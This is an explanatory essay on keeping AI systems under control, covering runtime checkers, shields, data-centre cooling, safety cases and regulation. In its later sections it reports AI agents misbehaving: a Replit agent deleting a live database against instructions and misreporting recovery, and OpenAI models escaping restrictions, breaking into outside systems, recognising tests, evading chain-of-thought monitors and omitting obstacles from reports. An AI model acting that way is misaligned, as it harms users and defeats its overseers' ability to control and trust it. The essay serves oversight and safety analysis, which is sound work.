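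In *runtime assurance*, the AI system proposes an action and a separate checker tests it before passing it on. If the checker cannot show that the action is safe, a simpler and better understood *fallback controller* takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled its wings and pulled it up. The system was checking a human pilot, but the same design works for an AI system.

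Suppose an AI system drives a truck in a mine towards a rock face at 10 metres per second and chooses a new action every half second. The fallback controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5), or 10 metres, to stop. With the truck 18 metres from the rock, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The AI system proposes holding the same speed for the next half second.
2. The checker predicts that this would leave the truck 13 metres from the rock.
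3. The checker calculates whether the fallback controller could still stop the truck from there. It could, with 3 metres to spare, so the truck carries out the proposal.

In the next cycle, the same proposal would leave only 8 metres. The checker rejects it, and the fallback controller brakes immediately and stops the truck 3 metres from the rock. A checker that tested only whether the truck would hit the rock in the next half second would have approved the second proposal, and by the following cycle the truck could not have stopped in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that currently break no safety rule from the smaller *safe set*, where a controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. *Certified Control* (2021) describes switching to the fallback controller at the edge of its *recovery region*, the states from which it can always regain control.

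Delays move that point further back. If the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, the truck travels 4 metres before it starts to slow and needs 14 metres to stop. The checker then has to reject the first proposal, at 18 metres.

Full braking is often more than the situation requires, so some checkers change the proposed action only as much as is needed to keep the truck in the safe set. At 13 metres, slowing at about 1.9 metres per second squared for the next half second would be enough if the brakes respond at once. Designers also have to decide when the AI system gets control back. Returning control as soon as the truck is safe may cause rapid switching between the two controllers, so some designs keep the fallback controller active until the truck meets a separate release condition.

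The hardest part for complicated equipment is working out the safe set. Engineers can calculate a fixed approximation in advance, which makes each check fast. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such approximations are conservative for nonlinear systems, so the checker overrides the AI system more often than necessary. Engineers can instead simulate the fallback controller's response during every cycle, although the predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

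*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks of this kind can replace an advance proof that the fallback controller is safe. A checker tests the AI system's next command together with a complete recovery plan. If the combination fails, the equipment follows the last recovery plan that passed. The paper proves that this method prevents collisions in a model of a group of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issue unsafe commands.

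Because the checker doesn't depend on how the AI system works, engineers can replace the AI system without verifying the checker again. But the checker does depend on a model of the equipment. If the road is wet and the brakes work half as well, the truck needs 20 metres to stop. A checker that still assumed a dry road would start braking 13 metres from the rock, and the truck would hit it at about 6 metres per second.

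### Allowing only what is safe in every possible state

If nobody can measure how slippery the road is, the checker can assume the worst condition that fits the readings. Carr, Junges and colleagues study a general version of this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). Their software keeps a list of every state consistent with the readings and actions so far. Unlike a belief state, the list contains no probabilities. A *shield* then blocks any action that could lead to harm from any state on the list.

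Suppose a pump sends cooling water to a factory through a pipe that bursts above 10 bar. Further along the pipe is a valve that the night shift may have left open or shut. An AI system chooses the pump's speed each minute:

| Pump speed | If the valve is open | If the valve is shut | Does the shield allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No flow, 0 bar | No flow, 0 bar | Yes |
| Half | 50 litres a minute, 2 bar | No flow, 4 bar | Yes |
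| Full | 100 litres a minute, 8 bar | 16 bar, and the pipe bursts | No |

Without a pressure gauge, the shield never allows more than half speed. If the valve is open, the factory gets 3,000 litres in the first hour instead of 6,000. With a gauge, the AI system can run the pump at half speed for one minute and read the pressure. A reading of 2 bar rules out a shut valve, so the shield allows full speed for the other 59 minutes and the factory gets 5,950 litres, which is 2,950 more than without the gauge. If the gauge shows 4 bar, the operator can switch off the pump and send someone to open the valve.

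The test is possible only because half speed is safe whether the valve is open or shut. If the pipe could withstand only 3 bar, the shield would keep the pump off. The pressure would then be zero in both states, so somebody would have to go and look at the valve.

The shield would make the same choices even if the valve had been open on 999 of the last 1,000 mornings. That is sensible if a burst pipe could kill someone, but if it would only wet the floor, the factory would be giving up half its water every day to prevent one spill in about three years.

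Ignoring probabilities also helps when operators know only part of the causal structure. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) point out in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that the region where an agent can guarantee safety does not depend on how likely each event is, so operators need to know what can happen after each action but not how often.

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six simulated tasks, most of which involved guiding a robot around a grid without a full view of it. They counted the training episodes in which the robot entered a forbidden state, such as a collision, and then counted again after training:

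| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each. The third row shows that an AI system's clean record can be a misleading reason to remove its shield. The robot had behaved safely because the shield blocked its unsafe actions, not because it had learned to avoid them. In one task, the robot could also use a turn to scan the whole grid. When the shield blocked two of its moves, the robot scanned, which reduced the number of possible states, much as the pressure reading does for the pump.

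These grids were small, with six cells to a side in some tasks. A real plant can have far more possible states than a computer can track. Ten valves have 1,024 combinations of open and shut positions, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ different sets of combinations that could still be possible at a given moment. If the valves do not affect one another, ten small shields can each track whether one valve is open, shut or unknown. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to keep the calculation manageable. Engineers could not separate the shields so easily in a plant where one valve changes the pressure at the next.

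### What the guarantee assumes

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield still prevents harm if its model includes events that cannot happen, although it may then block useful actions. The guarantee no longer holds if the model leaves out an event that can happen.

Suppose the factory's valve sometimes closes by itself while the pump is running. If the model omits this, the shield allows full speed after a reading of 2 bar, and the pipe bursts if the valve then closes. If the model includes it, no reading can justify full speed, because the valve might close a moment later. The factory could instead add a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 9 bar and can carry the pump's full flow. This would protect the pipe whatever the position of the other valve, so the AI system could run the pump at full speed.

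The model also has to include false readings. If the pressure gauge can stick at 2 bar, a reading of 2 bar does not rule out a shut valve. A second gauge of the same type may fail for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated AI components also tend to share faults, and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The factory could add a flow meter, for example, since water moves through the pipe only if the valve is open.

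Preventing harm is not enough to make a controller useful, since one that never starts the pump will never burst the pipe. Carr and colleagues can also guarantee that the AI system eventually reaches its goal, but this requires a model that includes every event that can happen and no others. If the model wrongly assumed that somebody was always on duty to open the valve, waiting for them would look like a workable plan. The guarantee also sets no time limit. In one of the grid tasks, a robot that chose randomly among the permitted actions reached its goal in only 8% of episodes.

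### Cooling Google's data centres

Google has used several of these safeguards to let an AI system control physical equipment. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. The system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google had the system control the equipment directly.

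Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the results of different settings and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety limits. It discarded actions to which it assigned low confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against a separate set of limits. If the AI system broke a limit, the equipment switched automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Staff could also return to the older control rules at any time.

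Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. When direct control began, energy efficiency was 12% better than in the past, and nine months later it was about 30% better. These are Google's own figures, from a simple before-and-after comparison.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, fairer comparison that Google, DeepMind and the equipment company Trane ran at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The AI system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

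Trane's controller had an advantage because engineers had tuned it before the trial. But the AI system saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, and the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so savings over a whole year could be smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says Google's 2016 result remains the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another operator could achieve.

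The trials also showed which limits software can guarantee. The AI system had to obey 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of permitted settings, and 24 limits on the sensor readings that followed. It could always obey the action limits because it chose the actions itself, but the sensor readings depended on how the building responded. Before each decision, the system considered about 100,000 possible actions and discarded those likely to break a limit, with a margin for uncertainty. Luo and colleagues still found it impossible to guarantee the sensor limits, although the system met them most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did.

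Writing the limits down was difficult too. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they had never needed to define every such situation in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI system with no permitted action at all. It was also hard to learn cause and effect from the old records, because the rule-based controller had kept many settings constant. Models trained on those records often predicted accurately without accounting for the effect of the AI system's own actions. The researchers discovered this by changing one setting in the model at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

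Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its cooling system in a simulator because applying a policy learned on live equipment could have led to unsafe temperatures.

### Government advice on industrial control

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the American agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes such as water treatment. The agencies first ask operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs. They also advise operators to limit AI control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and to make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control.

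The guidance is stricter about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. These models can invent plausible but false information, and AI systems in general may respond too slowly for real-time control. The agencies see language models mainly as tools for business networks, where they might work on data exported from the plant. They recommend sending data out of the plant's network so that the AI system doesn't need permanent access to that network.

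Keeping a person in the loop is hard. Google's staff found that applying recommendations took too much effort, and nobody could approve the mining truck's actions every half second. For decisions that fast, people can set the limits and the fallback in advance and watch for signs that either has stopped working.

Manual control also fails as a fallback if nobody remembers how to use it. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need during an outage. It suggests training them to check the AI system's outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. It also advises buyers to negotiate with suppliers for the ability to switch off AI features.

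### The Replit database deletion

AI agents that operate computers also have to act on systems whose state is partly hidden. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's view of a software system may be incomplete or out of date when it acts. A mistake that would put a wrong sentence in a chatbot's answer can lead an agent to delete a file.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. In messages that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". A language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but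 this one describes a misjudgment of the database's state. Empty results can come from an empty database, a failed query or a connection to the wrong database.

A shield would have blocked the command, because overwriting the database was harmless only if it really was empty. Counting the records through a separate connection would have served the same purpose as the pressure reading in the pump example.

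Restricting the agent's permissions would have been simpler still. The agent could fail to follow Lemkin's written instruction, but a database enforces its permissions whatever the agent outputs. If the agent's account had been allowed to read and add records but not to delete them or change the database's structure, the command would have failed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that agents could work on a copy.

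Permissions need to cover more than deletion. An agent allowed to edit records can ruin a database by overwriting every entry, so an operator might let it change 100 records an hour and require approval for more. Chen and colleagues note that one typed command can do the work of many clicks, which makes each mistake more serious. But a single click can be just as dangerous if it confirms a deletion.

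### Restores and compatible versions

The agent also wrote that nobody could recover the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. An operator should practise a restore beforehand to find out whether it works, and should not rely on an AI system's description of its own backups.

Having backups is not enough, because they can fail without anyone noticing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted data from the live database server, thinking he was working on the standby. The company then found that its regular backups had been failing because the backup program was an older version than the database required. The warning emails had not reached anyone. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, but lost the changes made since then.

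A test restore would have exposed the fault. Staff load the latest backup onto a separate machine, check that the records are complete, start the application and time the whole process. If backups run every night at 2 am, a deletion at 2 pm loses 12 hours of work, so the operator must decide whether that loss is acceptable. The AI system's account should have no access to the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the live data and the backups.

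Returning to an old software version can fail even when every file is intact. Suppose a hospital's old sepsis alert stores a 40% risk as 0.4 and a new version stores it as 40. After a rollback, the old version would read that 40 as a risk of 4,000%. The hospital can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one. The hospital should start writing the new format only once it is willing to roll back to that intermediate version rather than the original.

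Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose four checks before an upgrade:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Interface | Can the rest of the system still call the new version correctly? |
| Policy | Do the existing limits still constrain what it can do? |
| Behaviour | Does it act in new or unsafe ways? |
| Recovery | Do the fallback, safe stop and rollback still work? |

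The checks were tested on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. Installing every new version immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the checks, the success rate was 67.4% and no unsafe version went into use. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the faults in new versions, which tests in an isolated environment had missed. When a version's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases, even though the simulation was built to study it.

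## Safety cases, stage reviews and regulation

Before an operator expands the use of an AI system, someone has to combine the results of audits, silent trials, early stages and rollback drills into one decision. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

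A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the alert seriously harms no more than one patient in 200". *Evidence* is something people have observed, such as the results of a first stage. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and usually contains the assumptions about hidden state.

### Moving the hospital alert from one ward to ten

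Suppose the sepsis alert has run on one ward for five months, covering 750 patients, and staff have recorded no failures. In drills, monitoring caught 80% of the faults that engineers planted. The hospital now wants to use the alert on ten wards, which together treat 1,500 patients a month, and claims that it will fail for at most one patient in 200.

The argument uses the rule of three, adjusted for failures that monitoring misses:

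3/(0.8 × 750) = 0.5%, or one in 200.

This works only if monitoring catches real failures as often as planted ones, and if the nine new wards are no more dangerous than the first. Two of them might be more dangerous if, for example, they use the old type of bedside monitor that the alert misreads. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a *defeater*. The hospital can deal with this one by running the alert silently on those two wards first, or by leaving them out of the expansion.

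The full case needs several claims:

| Claim | Assumption about what the hospital can't see | Evidence | Observation that withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert catches at least 80% of serious infections | Recorded signs reflect infection in the same way on all ten wards | Silent trial on the new wards, with a specialist audit of a random sample | A repeat audit puts the share clearly below 80% |
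| No more than one patient in 200 suffers a failure | Monitoring catches real failures as often as planted ones, and the new wards are no more dangerous | 750 patients without a recorded failure, plus the drills | One confirmed failure |
| Other patients don't wait longer for a nurse | Nurses on the new wards have as much spare time as those on the first | Response times on the first ward | The average wait rises by more than a minute |
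| Staff can return to the old procedure within an hour | Nurses still know how to make the regular checks | A practice switch-off on the first ward | Staff miss checks during a drill |
| Patients fare better with the alert | Wards with and without the alert differ only by chance | None yet | No improvement by the end of the rollout |

The last claim has no evidence because a single ward offers no fair comparison. The hospital should admit this in the safety case rather than cite the alert's accuracy instead. It can then test the claim during the expansion by turning on the alert in the new wards in random order.

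The limit of one confirmed failure is justified because a failure rate of 0.5% would harm seven or eight patients a month on ten wards. The next three months would cover 4,500 patients, 7.5 times the first stage's effective sample of 600 after allowing for missed failures. With a 90% prior probability of no fault, conservative Bayesian inference guarantees only a 93% chance that those months will pass without a failure. The hospital therefore has to name someone who can switch off the alert at once, and it should set an expiry date for the permission.

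### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

A hospital director could approve this safety case without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be enough to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but that two changes have weakened that inference. Organisations are under pressure to decide faster, and AI tools can produce coherent documents even if nobody understands the subject.

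Their proposal, published in August 2026, adds two documents. The first, an *Understanding Basis*, sets out why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It has four parts:

- *Internal coherence*: the argument is logically sound and supports the main claim.
- *Tethering*: the argument rests on evidence and fact.
- *Felicitous falsehoods*: the simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision. The rule of three's assumption of independent patients, for example, is harmless for some faults but not for a fault in one type of monitor.
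- *External coherence*: the argument agrees with outside sources, or explains why it does not.

The second document, a *Personal Understanding Statement*, is a small safety case about the decision-maker. Its main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. They must show that they understand four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why the organisation framed the decision as it did. For each one, they must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

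An assessor could, for instance, ask the hospital director what will happen to the share of correct alerts if staff respond well. A director who expects it to stay the same might switch off a working alert when the share falls. The assessor might also ask about framing, such as whether the hospital had considered hiring more nurses instead of expanding the alert.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products. They considered the danger of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers' intentions. They challenged the claim that the company could take down a misbehaving agent in time. Someone has to respond after detecting a problem, the agent may become more capable in the meantime, and some of its code may already be in robots that customers own. They report that the method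 changed the decision, the system and the safety argument as the work went on. They also applied it to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book on advanced AI, to test it under much greater uncertainty.

This is early evidence. The researchers analysed both scenarios themselves and have not yet tried their tests of a decision-maker's understanding on anyone. Nobody has shown that people who pass such tests make better decisions. A manager might rehearse the answers or have an AI system write the statement, and an organisation under pressure to release has little time for a thorough assessment. A person can also understand a model well even though the model is wrong. In the 2003 blackout, MISO's engineer knew how the state estimator worked but had the wrong status for one line.

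### Staged review at OpenAI

AI developers also expand their own models in stages. On November 18, 2026, the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides the life of its most capable models into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what each stage involves:

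| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Evidence before the stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | For the largest training run, results from smaller ones |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their everyday work | Alignment, automatic blocking and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model, including replays of real programming work |
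| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic blocking and later investigations | Further safety tests, attempts to break the safeguards, a review of warnings from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm on its own. Internal deployment is much riskier because employees can give the model access to the internet, company messages and source code.

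OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for managing serious risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one early stage of a rollout, in which the company gave some employees limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but it got around its restrictions and published them on GitHub, a public site for software projects. In other cases, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something no one would have approved.

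OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and began to monitor whole sessions instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

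The limited stage let OpenAI find these problems before more people had access. But the replays, like the sycophancy tests OpenAI added after the GPT-4o rollback, covered only kinds of failure it had already seen. The pause also could not undo the publication. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other entrants in the same public programming contest had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

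OpenAI has also delayed work at other stages. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. In September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

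OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would help little if staff again took hours to give the order, so the company has also arranged for work to stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Later that month, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said it did so because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

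### Hidden state inside the model

When a developer reviews an AI model, part of the hidden state is in the model itself, whereas in a hospital it is mainly in the patients. Developers can record every number in a model's calculations, but they cannot reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation.

They test its behaviour instead, but these tests are less informative if the model can recognise them. The blogger thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this *evaluation awareness* than GPT-6 Astra. A model that always respects its limits would get the same results in recognised tests as one that respects them only in those tests. More tests of the same kind would not tell the two models apart, just as more readings of the total cannot show how much is in each of two tanks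 with equal drain rates.

Test recognition can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. Then 1,500 clean tests provide only as much information about ordinary use as 150 unrecognised ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the rate of misbehaviour instead of 0.2%. A developer cannot just discard the recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. Replays of real work are harder for a model to tell apart from ordinary use, which is a good reason for OpenAI to include them.

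Monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, gives developers another source of information. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. Developers therefore cannot assume a monitor that worked for one model will work as well for the next.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model communicated poorly about completed work. Outsiders cannot tell from the comparison with GPT-6 Astra whether GPT-6.2 passed a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. They would need results for all three models against a limit that OpenAI had fixed beforehand.

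### The developer as judge of its own evidence

A serious objection to this system is that OpenAI produces the evidence, sets the standard, makes the decision and stands to gain from a release. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders and, according to 日本時事新聞, also settles disagreements about whether to disclose an incident.

The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. Reuters had found that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In September 2026 the company began publishing regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models. California has since sued OpenAI.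 The state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to rule on the allegation.

OpenAI has responded to such concerns by letting in outsiders. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo will examine four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

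1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

These resemble the claims of a safety case, and the evidence for the third claim is only as reliable as the monitoring described in the fourth.

The assessors have limited access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. The pilot projects are short, assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's first project covers a single large training run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo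 may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that external auditors may lack important data, while internal ones may have a conflict of interest. They developed a method for outsiders to assess how an organisation built and runs a system, as well as how the system performs. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system, but did not test whether better procedures lead to better outcomes.

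OpenAI does not claim to have a full safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not internal or external deployment.

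### Gaps in the rules on internal use

Testing an AI agent can harm outsiders, whereas a hospital's silent trial cannot affect patients' care. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that none of the versions involved were available to the public. OpenAI disclosed the break-in one day after publishing its account of the long-running model.

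Legal duties that begin with a public release come too late for such cases, and may never apply to some models. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that certain unreleased models had become harder to control and might never leave the companies, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how four sets of rules treated internal use as of January 2026 and found three gaps.

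The scope of the rules is often unclear. The EU AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those built solely for scientific research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use but don't define important terms such as "extensively". A proposed US federal law could be enforced only after a company released a system externally.

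The rules also suit products that change in distinct versions, but a company can change an internal system continuously. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use but do not define which changes between summaries require an update. Under the EU rules, the developer judges whether a change is important enough to require a new assessment.

Regulators depend on companies for information. Customers and researchers can report faults in a public product, but they cannot see one that a company uses only internally. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but neither state has an independent way to verify what companies submit. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

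OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of the company's internal practices go further than the law requires. Those practices may be valuable, but OpenAI can change them without a regulator's consent.

### Rules on changing and expanding a system

Medical and vehicle regulators have more experience of deciding when a system needs a new review. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

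For example, the supplier of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it every year and release only versions that pass a stated test. Extending the alert from adults to children would fall outside that plan and probably need a new application. The plan also depends on a sound test. If the supplier judged each new version by its AUROC on patients whose treatment the alert had already influenced, it could reject a useful version or approve a harmful one.

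The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to report serious incidents. Depending on the system, the supplier or an outside body assesses it before sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, although changes that the supplier planned and documented at the start can be exempt, much as under the FDA's approach. An amending law postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, so it probably applies to a sepsis alert sold as a medical device.

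Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard for government AI in 2025. Under the standard, agencies should introduce systems in phases and prepare a way to return to the last stable version. This is closer to the staged rollout described here than the FDA or EU rules are, but the agency that wants to use the system also runs the checks.

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and self-driving software does not need approval before sale. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company needs further approval to operate in conditions that its deployment permit does not cover. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

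California's regulator can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. Even a regulator with strong powers may depend on a company's account of what happened.

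| Rules | Who reviews | What triggers a new review | Must the operator show that the system causes a benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The FDA, before sale | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Not as a general rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier or an outside body before sale, and national authorities afterwards | A substantial modification | No |
| Australian government standard | The agency using the system | A new version or poor monitoring results, under the agency's own plan | No |
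| California vehicle permits | State regulators | A move to the next permit, or to conditions outside the present one | No, but it must provide evidence of safety |

The FDA and EU rules mainly concern changes to the system itself, so a hospital could normally extend an unchanged alert from one ward to ten without triggering either. The FDA clears many devices as substantially equivalent to ones already on the market, usually without requiring a randomised trial. A supplier may therefore be allowed to sell an alert before anyone has shown that patients do better with it.

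There are also no formal guidelines for silent trials, so the hospital has to set most of these requirements itself. It can write them into its contract with the supplier and have people who do not report to the project's sponsor review the evidence before each expansion.
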